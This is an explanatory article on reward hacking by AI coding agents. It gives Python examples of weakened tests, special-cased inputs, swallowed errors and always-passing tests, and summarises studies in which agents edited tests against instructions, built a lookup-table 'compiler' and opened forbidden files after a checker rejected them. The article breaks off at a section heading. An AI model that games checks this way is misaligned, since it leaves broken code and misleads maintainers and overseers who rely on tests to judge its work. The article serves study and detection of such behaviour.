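# Weakened tests and special-cased code left in codebases by AI coding agents

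## Tests, pull requests and what counts as a reward hack

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and taking in the results until it judges the task complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use compilers, debuggers, test frameworks and version control much as programmers do, while a developer may supply goals, constraints or feedback. Automated tests give the agent much of its information about whether its work is correct. Sometimes the agent makes a failing test pass without fixing the software. It may relax the test, write code that recognises the tested input, or hide the error. Once such a change enters a shared codebase, other people build on it, and a fault that the test used to expose can go unnoticed.

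### What a test checks

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, often a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts: the input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The paper's running example is a function that returns "true" for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A test might run the function on 1900. Its oracle would usually be a one-line assertion that the answer is "false". If the function returns "true", the assertion fails and the test framework reports a failure.

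A project keeps its tests together in a suite, and programmers say that the suite passes, or is green, when no test in it fails. A pass shows only that the code gave the expected results in the cases tested. Suppose a programmer forgets the rule about centuries and writes a function that checks only whether the year divides by 4. Tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 will all pass, and only a test on a year like 1900 will expose the fault. The expected results must also be right, so a suite is only as reliable as its oracles. If somebody had written into the test that 1900 is a leap year, the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail.

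The right answer is harder to determine for most programs than for leap years. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle's author might take the expected answer from a written description of the intended behaviour, an independent program that does the same job, or the existing code and its tests. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle based on the existing code and tests accepts whatever the code does now, so it catches later changes but misses faults that are already there.

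People can also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and treats the author of a proposed change, "the person (or machine)" behind it, as deciding in practice whether a test result is acceptable. When the author is an agent, it both writes the code and decides what to do about a test the code fails.

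### From a working copy to merged code

A codebase lives in a repository, which holds the current files and the history of changes to them. Contributors normally work on a branch, a separate line of work, instead of editing the main version directly. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a contributor creates a branch, records changes on it as commits, and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the branch into the project's shared base branch.

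Coding agents follow the same process. GitHub describes how its Copilot cloud agent can take a task from an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request for a feature. The agent then researches the repository, makes a plan and edits the code on a branch. It works in its own temporary environment, where it can run the project's tests before anyone looks at the result. A developer can then read the diff (the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes), ask for revisions, and create a pull request.

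Projects usually set up continuous integration (CI), which automatically runs tests and other checks on each proposed change. Reviewers see the results beside the diff. A project can also make some checks compulsory. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check must have the status "successful", "skipped" or "neutral" before collaborators can change a protected branch. But CI normally runs the tests as they stand in the proposed version, so if the pull request has removed the assertion that would have failed, CI reports success. Only someone who reads the diff and knows what the old assertion was for can see that a check has been lost.

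Merging makes the change part of the base branch, so the next contributor to branch from it gets the weakened test as part of the current code. The history still shows who changed the line and when, but a contributor has to think to check it. An agent depends even more on the files, because it normally keeps no memory from one episode (one agent's work on one task) to the next except what it left in them.

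Problems in tests are especially likely to persist. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier work by Tufano and others, who found that design problems in tests mostly date from a test's first version and that developers rarely remove them. These problems, called test smells, make a test harder for later contributors to read or change, though it may still catch faults reliably. The finding therefore shows how little attention old tests get, but it doesn't measure how long a weakened test survives. Milanese and colleagues also observe that adding a test is a largely self-contained job, whereas modifying or deleting one requires understanding what it checks and why it should change.

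### Training on test results

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. For programming tasks, the reward commonly comes from tests.

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build such tasks by searching public repositories for issues that have already been fixed and resetting the repository to its state before the fix. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue. The scoring procedure then runs tests that the agent has not seen, chosen because they fail on the old code and pass with the real fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, gives a more detailed version. The team's software splits a merged pull request into the fix and its tests, restores the faulty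 code, and confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The reward has only two values, for pass and fail.

Test results are a convenient but sometimes poor measure of whether code does what the user wants, because a correct solution can fail and a wrong one can pass. The Qwen team found tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the written instructions, and tests that required a typo in the output because the original project contained one. The full purpose of a change may also depend on conversations between maintainers or project habits that the agent doesn't see.

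Training makes this mismatch matter more, because a pass earns the same reward whether the agent repaired the fault or satisfied the tests some other way, and training strengthens whichever behaviour earned it. DeepMind (2020) called the general problem "specification gaming" and compared it to a student who gets the marks by copying another's homework without learning the material. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. Under this definition, a proxy is "unhackable" only if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. A test suite that the agent can edit fails this condition, because an agent that switches from repairing faults to deleting failing tests will pass more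 often and fix less.

### Defining a hack by its effect

In a codebase, a reward hack is a change that satisfies a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. This definition depends on what people wanted from the software, not on what the model was trying to do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a similar two-part test: the model's developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on an evaluation. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise held in 2025 that cheating in AI evaluations should be judged by the evaluator's intent rather than the model's, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. Similarly, in software, maintainers inherit the agent's edits, and a test that has lost its assertion misses the same faults whether the agent meant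 to deceive anyone or misread the task.

This choice leaves out some behaviour that other researchers count. *Coding or Cheating?* concentrates on agents that recover the known solution from the repository they are working in. *The Verification Horizon* also treats a pass as a hack if the agent reached it illegitimately, such as by finding the original fix on the internet. Counting these cases is right when the aim is to train or grade a model, but an agent that copies the true fix leaves correct code behind, so the code's maintainers lose nothing.

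A definition based on effect also excludes unsuccessful attempts, since they don't cause any check to pass. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes runs in which an agent wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although the task environment contained no answers. METR decided to count these runs as reward hacking, but said it was unclear whether they amounted to cheating.

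Judging by effect does require some way of finding out whether the work was done. Researchers often use held-out tests, which the agent cannot see. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, give an agent a specification and a set of visible tests, and afterwards run a second, hidden set that combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might need both in one query. Their measure is

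Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of hidden ones. They call any positive Δ reward hacking. That is broader than the definition above, because the gap also appears when an agent builds each feature in good faith and fails to make them work together, which most programmers would call a bug. Held-out tests can show that a pass was hollow, but someone still has to read the code to learn why.

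Three kinds of edit matter most for what stays in a codebase:

- Test weakening means changing, skipping or deleting a test so that it detects less, although the intended behaviour of the software has not changed.
- Special-casing means writing code that recognises particular tested inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them.
- Error suppression means catching, silencing or replacing an error so that a check passes while the fault remains.

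### Why the term covers deployed agents

A coding agent working in someone's repository receives no training reward, so "reward hack" is, strictly speaking, a term borrowed from training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some researchers use it only for training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training ends. METR uses the term in the wider sense for its own evaluations, where no reward depends on the score, because it takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

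That explanation is plausible, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic attributed special-casing by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at least partly to training that had rewarded it. But it may not explain every case. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, and lists ways that task gaming could arise without such exploitation. A model might learn persistence from sound rewards and then persist in the wrong way, or it might pick up the behaviour from training documents about reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a paper from the campaigning Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also accepts that the problem can arise without reinforcement learning wherever one measure stands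 in for another.

The distinction matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop the behaviour, but less to a maintainer. For a maintainer, a passing check acts like reward in training because it is the signal that lets the work go forward.

### Ordinary bugs, technical debt and legitimate changes

An ordinary bug either fails a check or isn't covered by one. The leap-year function that ignores centuries has such a bug. If no test uses a century year that isn't a leap year, the suite misses the bug. If a test on 1900 fails and is left failing, the bug is at least visible. But if the agent adds a line that returns "false" only for 1900, the test passes while 1800 and 2100 still come out wrong. This reward hack leaves the fault in place and adds false evidence that the century rule works.

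Technical debt is a shortcut that makes later work harder. A team may knowingly accept it, for instance when it switches off an unreliable test before a release and records a task to repair it. An agent can make the same edit. The team has knowingly taken on debt if the agent explains in the pull request that it skipped a failing test and the reviewer agrees, but not if the agent presents the task as finished without mentioning the skipped test. The distinction can also become less clear over time, because someone who finds the skipped test a year later may never see the discussion that justified it.

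Many edits to tests are correct, because old tests have to change when a project changes what its software should do. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Pinto and others, made before coding agents existed, which found that developers deleted tests that had begun to fail more often than they repaired them. They usually deleted a test because the code it tested no longer existed. A deleted test is therefore weak evidence of a hack by itself. To identify a hack, an observer needs to know what the software was supposed to do before and after the change, and repositories often record that poorly.

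### From one edit to later work

A reward hack affects a codebase over time only if four things happen in order. First, an agent makes the change, typically when it must pass a check to finish its task. Second, someone merges it. CI is already green by then, so only the diff can reveal the hack. Third, the change stays in the code, because a passing test gives maintainers no reason to revisit it. Fourth, later work builds on the change or copies it. For example, a developer who extends the leap-year function into a calendar for the year 2100 sees the tests pass and builds on a function that gives the wrong answer. An agent on the same task may read the special line for 1900 as the project's way of handling centuries and add another for 2100.

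## What the edits look like and what each leaves in the code

Suppose an online shop gives 10% off orders of 100 or more, and a programmer has typed the threshold as 200 by mistake. The shop's code and one of its tests, written in Python, look like this:

```python
def total(amount):
    if amount >= 200:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount

def test_discount():
    assert total(150) == 135
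```

The test runs the function on an order of 150, which should cost 135 after the discount. Because 150 is below 200, the function returns 150 and the assertion fails. An agent that has to get the suite passing can repair the fault by changing one number:

```python
    if amount >= 100:
```

With the threshold corrected, an order of 150 costs 135, an order of 160 costs 144, and an order of 99 still costs 99. The test is unchanged and will fail again if someone restores the wrong threshold. The agent could also make the test pass in several ways that leave the shop overcharging customers.

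### Weakening the test

One way is to change the expected value:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert total(150) == 150
```

The function is still wrong, but the test now matches the faulty code, so it passes. This probably causes more trouble later than any other way of weakening a test, because the repository now contains a false statement of the shop's pricing rule, and a maintainer who corrects the threshold will make the test fail.

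The agent could instead remove the assertion. The test keeps its name and still calls the function, but it now passes unless the function crashes. Many teams measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, but it stays the same because the test still runs the same lines. A milder edit loosens the assertion, for example to require only that the total is greater than zero, which is true of both 135 and 150.

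An agent can skip a test by adding a one-line marker above it. The framework then doesn't run the test and reports it as skipped instead of failed. A similar marker makes the framework treat a failure as acceptable. In both cases the original assertion stays in the file, with the correct figure of 135, so a later reader can restore the check. If the agent deletes the test, that figure remains only in the version history.

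### Special-casing the tested input

An agent can also leave the test alone and add a branch to the function:

```python
def total(amount):
    if amount == 150:
        return 135
    if amount >= 200:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

The test passes, but an order of 160 still costs 160 when it should cost 144. The repository now contains a correct test and a wrong rule, and the test can no longer expose the rule because the new branch returns the expected result for the only input the test checks.

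This branch is easy to spot. An agent could also have lowered the threshold to 150, which passes the same test and looks like an ordinary business rule, although it denies the discount to an order of 120. A reader couldn't tell from the diff alone whether the agent had fitted the number to the test or misread the requirement.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited solutions that had already passed coding benchmarks. Its auditing agent writes extra tests from the task's written requirements and keeps only those that the benchmark's reference solution passes. One task came from Open Library, an online book catalogue. When the software moves users' notes from one record to another, a note may collide with one already there. The software should keep both notes, move any others that it can, and report how many moves failed. The benchmark's test set up exactly one collision and expected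 a count of one. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol hard-coded the count as 1 and made any collision cancel the whole update.

That solution passed without the agent editing any tests. The new tests exposed it by creating several collisions at once, by mixing a colliding note with one that could have moved, and by directly calling a helper function that still deleted notes. The agent's version failed these tests, while the reference solution passed them all.

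Code can also satisfy a test without checking for particular inputs, by producing only the property the test measures. Yao and colleagues describe another task in which a test required one compressed file to be smaller than another and checked only their lengths. When the first file came out too large, the agent's code cut bytes off the end until it was small enough. The shortened file passed the length check, but it was no longer a valid compressed file, and nobody could have recovered the data from it.

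The most extreme published case is in *SpecBench*, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that compares visible tests with hidden ones. The task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a C compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the source code it received, looked it up in the table, and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

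Earlier in the same run, Codex had also written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The run used a search program called AIDE, which keeps several candidate versions and favours the one with the best score on the visible tests, so it selected the table over the working compiler. Any team that accepts whichever version passes more tests would make the same choice.

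Zhao and colleagues also ran these tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler largely worked, but its 97.8% pass rate on the visible tests was almost the same as a lookup table's. It passed 83.3% of the hidden tests. Nearly all of its shortfall came from failing to reject invalid programs, because the suite used to develop it contained only valid ones.

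### Suppressing the error

Some checks fail because the program stops with an error. Suppose the shop's price list has no entry for a lamp that the shop sells. Looking up the price raises an error, and a test that runs an order through the checkout fails. The honest response is to add the missing price, or to refuse the order with a clear message until somebody does. An agent can also write this:

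```python
def price_of(item):
    try:
        return PRICES[item]
    except KeyError:
        return 0
```

The code catches the error and uses a price of zero instead. If the test checks only that the checkout finishes, it passes, and the shop charges nothing for lamps. The wrong price can also cancel a discount. With the discount threshold corrected, a chair at 80 and a lamp at 40 should cost 108 together. With the lamp at zero, the order totals 80, which is too little for a discount, so the customer pays 80.

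The entry is still missing after the edit, but the program no longer stops there. It produces an ordinary-looking number instead, and the first sign of trouble may be a discrepancy in the accounts weeks later. Other versions of this edit write the error to a log that nobody reads, or return an empty list where the program should have reported a failure.

Catching an error is often good programming. An online shop might sensibly show its pages without customer reviews when the review service is down. The edit becomes a hack when the software was supposed to report the error, or when the edit substitutes a made-up value for one the software was supposed to produce. Zero is an especially bad substitute for a missing price because some items might really be free, and later code can't distinguish them from items whose price is missing.

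### Changing what runs, deleting the feature and adding empty tests

A project's configuration determines which tests run, how long each may take, whether the framework retries a failure, and which versions of other software the tests use. If an agent changes these settings so that a failing test no longer runs, or runs under easier conditions, the suite passes although neither the function nor the test has changed. The altered setting is usually in a different file from the test it affects, and it may apply to many tests, including ones added later.

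These edits are hard to judge because projects have good reasons to make them. In one example from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned a rule to skip certain tests on versions of an underlying toolkit where the feature could not work. The Qwen team classifies this as tampering with the evaluation but warns that such changes need to be distinguished from legitimate compatibility handling. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) has a clearer example among its 517 synthetic coding sessions. Asked to meet a speed requirement, the assistant changes a timeout and leaves the slow code as it was.

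An agent can also delete the feature that fails. In the shop example, it could remove the discount and its test, leaving a one-line function that returns the full amount. No test fails, and the code is tidy and consistent, but no customer gets a discount. The edit looks like routine cleanup, where a test is deleted along with the code it covers, so only someone who knows that the shop still offers the discount can see that anything is wrong.

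Finally, an agent may add a test that cannot fail, often as evidence that it has finished the job:

```python
def test_discount_is_correct():
    assert total(150) == total(150)
```

This test compares the function's answer with itself, so it passes whatever the function returns. Less obvious versions calculate the expected result with the same faulty rule, or replace the function with a stand-in that returns 135 and then check the stand-in. Each version adds a passing test with a reassuring name to the repository, so a reader who counts tests will think the discount is better protected than before.

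Running the new test on the old code helps to find such cases. Yao and colleagues keep a copy of each repository without the agent's changes, because a test that already passes there doesn't show whether the agent fixed the fault. Such a test may still guard against breaking features that work. In *FrogNano*, a report on training a small coding agent, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) supplemented the usual tests, which fail until the fix, with tests that had to pass throughout, so that a repair would not break working features. To learn whether a test can fail at all, someone has to break the code on purpose and run the test again, which is called mutation testing. The test above would still pass however the discount function was broken, as long as the function ran and gave the same answer twice.

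### Where published taxonomies disagree

Researchers classify these edits differently, partly because they are asking different questions. *The Verification Horizon* lists seven behaviours. Changes to assertions, expected outputs, stored results and skips count as "test-oracle tampering". Changes to the settings under which tests run count as "evaluation-harness tampering", and code shaped around known test inputs counts as "visible-test overfitting". In the other four, the agent reaches its answer by copying a known solution, searching for the fix online, searching the repository's history, or reasoning about how the grader works. These four matter for training but fall outside a definition based on effect.

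The audit by Yao and colleagues looks mainly at what the finished code does, checking for five kinds of hack: expected values written into the code, special treatment of tested inputs, code that detects a test environment, tampering with the test machinery, and unfinished functions behind a layer that satisfies the tests. It has no separate check for weakened tests. That is reasonable where a benchmark restores its own test files before grading, as the one with the Open Library task does, because edits to those files then don't affect the score.

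Kim and colleagues used similar protection for their tests but still counted attempted hacks. If the agent's submission tried to overwrite a grading test, the grader restored the original, and no hack succeeded. Most of the confirmed attempts were in the category "Weaken graded test". In an ordinary repository, nobody restores the original test, so the same edit would stay unless a reviewer objected. A benchmark that protects its tests can therefore make this kind of edit look harmless, even though it is among the more damaging kinds in ordinary repositories.

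For special-casing, the disagreement is about classification. Deshpande and colleagues divide hacks into 54 types in ten broader categories, and they put hard-coded values under degraded solution quality, separate from code that targets specific tests. The types overlap, and about 39% of the sessions have more than one label, most often modifying tests and targeting test cases. Any count of how common a form is depends on where a study draws these boundaries, so two studies that report on "hard-coding" or "overfitting" may be counting different edits.

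The Qwen team's category of overfitting includes doubtful cases. Its example comes from Carbon, a date-handling library. An agent noticed that the tests set the library's conversion factors to their defaults and expected calendar arithmetic, so it added a condition that distinguished default factors from custom ones. The condition may have been written only to pass the tests, or it may be how the library ought to behave. *The Verification Horizon* claims only that the patch "may overfit".

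Neither the Qwen team's seven behaviours nor the five checks by Yao and colleagues include error suppression as a separate item, although their audit could catch it as a general defect. *The Verification Horizon* counts workarounds that "merely suppress symptoms" among valid solutions, and treats them as a matter of engineering quality that a pass-or-fail reward can't measure. That view seems too generous for the lamp example, where the shop needed a price and the edit produced a false one. It fits better when a workaround clumsily delivers what the user asked for.

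The taxonomies also have to separate hacks from incomplete work. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to make the music server Navidrome find the image files for each album and store their locations in its database. The agent wrote the code to find the images but never created the database column for their locations. The solution passed because the benchmark tested only whether the images were found. Yao and colleagues attribute this to missing tests and do not call it a hack, which seems right, because the agent had done the work that was tested. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their discussion, but their score doesn't reflect it. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which they describe as a natural result of working feature by feature, not a deliberate hack.

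### When the same diff is a repair

Whether an edit weakens a test or maintains it can depend on facts that aren't in the diff. The edit that changed the expected total from 135 to 150 would produce the same diff in both cases. If the shop has raised its discount threshold to 200, the code is right, the test is out of date, and changing the test is the correct repair. The "honest fix" from the start of this example would then be a mistake, because it would give discounts that the shop no longer offers.

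Settling the question takes a record of the requirement from someone entitled to set it, such as the issue that asked for the change or the shop's current pricing policy. If an agent writes in the pull request that "the requirement has changed", that claim needs to be checked against the record. Sometimes the record shows that the test was wrong from the beginning. The test that the Qwen team found in its training data, which required a typo in the output, would need a new expected value even though the intended behaviour had never changed.

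Requirements can also be unclear, in which case two careful readers may disagree about which side is wrong. Yao and colleagues faced this problem because some of their new tests checked behaviour that the task only implied. They used the models as a sample of readers. If the written task states a requirement, a solution that ignores it counts as wrong, however many models ignored it. If the task only implies the requirement, a solution that misses it counts as wrong when at most half of the models missed it. When more than half did, they attribute the failure to the task's wording.

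One task involved a flag showing whether a text window was following the newest entries, but never defined the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 solutions in the audit followed one interpretation and the reference solution followed the other, so the audit did not count the difference against them. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE were unclear in at least one respect. This number is only a rough guide because, as Yao and colleagues point out, models may share a misreading, or may skip a requirement they understood, since test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour.

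Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on an outside service. Skipping such a test for a while, retrying it or allowing it more time can be sensible. Running the original test many times on the code from before the agent's change will show whether it fails only some of the time. The discount test would fail on every run, so an agent that skipped it as flaky would be wrong. Even a flaky test deserves some care, since the irregular results may come from a fault in the software. If two customers can buy the last lamp at the same moment, a test of the stock count may fail only occasionally, and skipping it would hide the fault.

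Snapshot files make weakening particularly easy to overlook. A snapshot is a stored copy of a program's earlier output, such as a complete receipt, and the test checks that the current output matches it. When a team redesigns the receipt, every snapshot of it goes out of date, and a single command can usually regenerate them all. This is normal maintenance, but the command saves whatever the program now produces. If the redesign adds a logo and the same change breaks the discount, the new snapshot will contain the logo and the undiscounted total of 150, and the test will pass. *The Verification Horizon* lists updated snapshots as evidence of tampering, which is too broad as a rule for ordinary projects. A reviewer has to check whether the task explains each difference between the old and new output, and the redesign explains the logo but not the higher total.

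The record of the agent's session may show why the agent made an edit, but an edit's effect can differ from what the agent intended. *The Verification Horizon* reports an agent whose instructions said that it did not have to modify the tests "in any way". The agent wrote a test that reproduced the bug and put it in a new file. The Qwen team counts this as tampering because the file went into the project's test directory and could affect grading if it stayed there. The edit weakened no existing check, however, and maintainers usually welcome a test that reproduces a real bug.

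Kim and colleagues automatically screened their agent's sessions for suspicious actions, such as editing test files or inspecting earlier commits, and flagged 21.3% of them. Language models then judged the flagged sessions by majority vote and confirmed attempted hacks in only about 2.5% of all sessions, or roughly one in nine of those flagged. The judges agreed well but not completely, with a kappa of 0.746, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The software engineers who reviewed sessions for Deshpande and colleagues agreed at a similar level, with a kappa of 0.776, on whether a session contained a hack at all.

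Testing the finished code on new inputs often gives a firmer answer if the requirement is clear. A single order of 160 distinguishes the corrected threshold from the branch for 150. But such a test shows only that the code is wrong, not why. The Open Library task described its example as recording "one failure" and required conflicting notes to stay unchanged. Yao and colleagues accept that a reader could take this as permission to cancel the whole update, so they do not treat the constant 1 as proof of deliberate gaming. They base their verdict on tests showing that movable notes were not moved and that the helper function deleted notes it should have kept.

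## When agents do this, and how often in controlled tests

A coding agent seldom needs a hack when it can pass the tests by doing the work, so researchers who want to observe hacks set tasks that are difficult or impossible to complete honestly. They report hacking rates from under 1% to 100%, and the same model can have rates near both ends of that range.

### Tests that contradict the task

Early reports were anecdotal. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with a clock function to fool the software scoring it, and a developer complained online that an assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) measured the behaviour by altering existing coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass. Some tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and others from SWE-bench,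 which contains real issues in Python projects, where a repair may involve several files.

A "one-off" task has a single wrong expected value. In the leap-year example, the task description would still say 1900 was not a leap year, but the test would require "true". A "conflicting" task keeps the correct assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered test that passed with the project's real fix or with no fix.

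The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, learning after each attempt which tests had failed. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, so Zhong and colleagues use the pass rate as the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for this gap, because the agents on SWE-bench had both more files and more tools.

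A pass on an impossible task doesn't always leave bad code behind. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the altered test required a copy of a certain object to have a different class from the original, although in Python the class stays the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the reported issue correctly, noticed that the test was wrong, reversed its assertion, and said so in its summary. The agent had disobeyed its instructions, but both the code and the test were now right, so the edit counts as a repair under a definition based on effect.

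Claude Opus 4.1 produced a worse result in a task from the web framework Django, which asked for the database code to stop relying on two outdated option names. The agent first wrote code that preferred the new name. When the altered test failed, it switched the preference back to the old name, citing backward compatibility. The resulting code contradicted the request.

The cheating rate counts an edit that restores a test's correct expectation the same as one that doesn't. This matters most for the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, because over 79% of their passes on conflicting SWE-bench tasks came from editing tests, and some of those edits may have restored the correct expectation. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, similarly objects that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to repair them and say so.

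Tests can also contradict a task by accident. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and found nine ambiguous ones, whose tests either broke the problem's rules or accepted only one of several correct answers. For some, the accepted answer was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it from the tests or changing the tests. Each agent could edit the test cases and the script that ran them, both of which were in its working folder. The researchers held back some test cases, used language models to screen the solutions, and reviewed the flagged ones themselves.

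Of the 145 unambiguous problems, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded answers in one, Claude Code (Sonnet 4) in three, and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in none. Of the nine ambiguous problems, they hard-coded answers in four, three and two, respectively. Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but all three agents hard-coded answers in a much larger share of the ambiguous problems.

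### Tasks that are too hard or too long

An agent may be unable to solve a task even when its tests are sound. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Code gave what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution to about a fifth of the unambiguous problems. Such a program might try every possibility for small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones. They class this as undesirable but not quite as reward hacking, because it may be the agent's best effort. Most of these programs failed the visible tests. Heuristic solutions passed all the visible tests on only about 4% of the problems, and only in those cases would the test results mislead a user.

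Models can also resort to hacks when given hard targets in real codebases. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them*, a post about the benchmark GSO, describes tasks in which a model must speed up existing software while preserving its behaviour. To succeed, the model must achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. The benchmark's team added an automated detector, which classified 30% of attempts as hacks for the model with the highest rate. The correctness tests had missed these hacks. The 30% figure depends on how accurately the detector classified attempts.

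Phan and colleagues changed the apparent difficulty of a task by rewriting one sentence. In an existing chess evaluation, agents played against an unnamed opponent and could secretly ask a chess engine for moves. The original prompt described the evaluation as measuring the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do through its own play. The revised prompt referred to playing ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of twenty games under the original wording and in 15% under the revised wording. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30% to zero. The revision may also have clarified that the evaluators wanted the agent's own moves, so the change in apparent difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

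The main evidence on code length comes from *SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, which compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Its 30 tasks range from a parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests almost regardless of size. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

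Some of this growth probably comes from thinner testing. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average for about 5,000 lines of reference code, and the long ones have 54 for about 46,000. The long tasks therefore have about a ninth as many visible tests per line, and their features can interact in more ways. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved.

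*SpecBench* also examined a selection of the finished programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup-table compiler were rare. Most gaps came from features that worked separately but failed when combined. The paper is therefore good evidence that passing tests are a less reliable sign of working code on long tasks, but it gives little support to the claim that long tasks make agents more likely to exploit the tests deliberately.

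The same distinction helps explain why results for stronger models differ between studies. In *SpecBench*, models with higher scores on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers, and Rogero also describes the results as mixed. A likely reason is that a stronger model is better at building a database whose features work together, but on a task that can't be passed honestly, extra skill can only help the agent cheat.

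Gabor and colleagues found a decline in hacking among Anthropic's reasoning models. But they tested every model on the same problems, and they warn that a newer model may hack less because it can solve more of those problems legitimately. It might still hack on harder ones.

### Tests that the agent can see and edit

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. When they hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the possible tasks and stopped the agents from weakening the tests, but the agents could still special-case the inputs.

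How much read-only access to tests helps depends on how a model usually gets around them. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one Django task with contradictory assertions, GPT-5 created a type of error code that counts as equal to any string, so both assertions passed. Any later code that compares such an error code with a string would also find them equal.

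Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Ordinary coding agents nearly always get this kind of feedback.

In a *CheatBench* session involving biology rather than programming, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as a test of its own ability. After a checker rejected seven attempts, the model searched the file system for a colleague's accepted designs, which it was forbidden to use. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file with its next command.

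### Training that rewarded passing

Anthropic partly blamed Claude Sonnet 3.7's special-casing on training that had rewarded it. Gabor and colleagues found that the model hacked unusually often on unambiguous problems, and it cheated more than newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*. These results give some support to Anthropic's explanation, but the comparisons didn't vary only the training.

Zhao and colleagues cite a more direct result from a benchmark by Thaman (2026) of agents that use tools, in which reinforcement learning after a model's initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Agents can also exploit rewards that don't come from tests. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to fill their answers with disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty.

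These results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning in general from the effect of tests that accept bad solutions. Zhong and colleagues don't say what causes the behaviour, but they note that models from different developers cheat in different ways, which makes it unlikely that model size alone explains it.

### Security patches that only stop the crash

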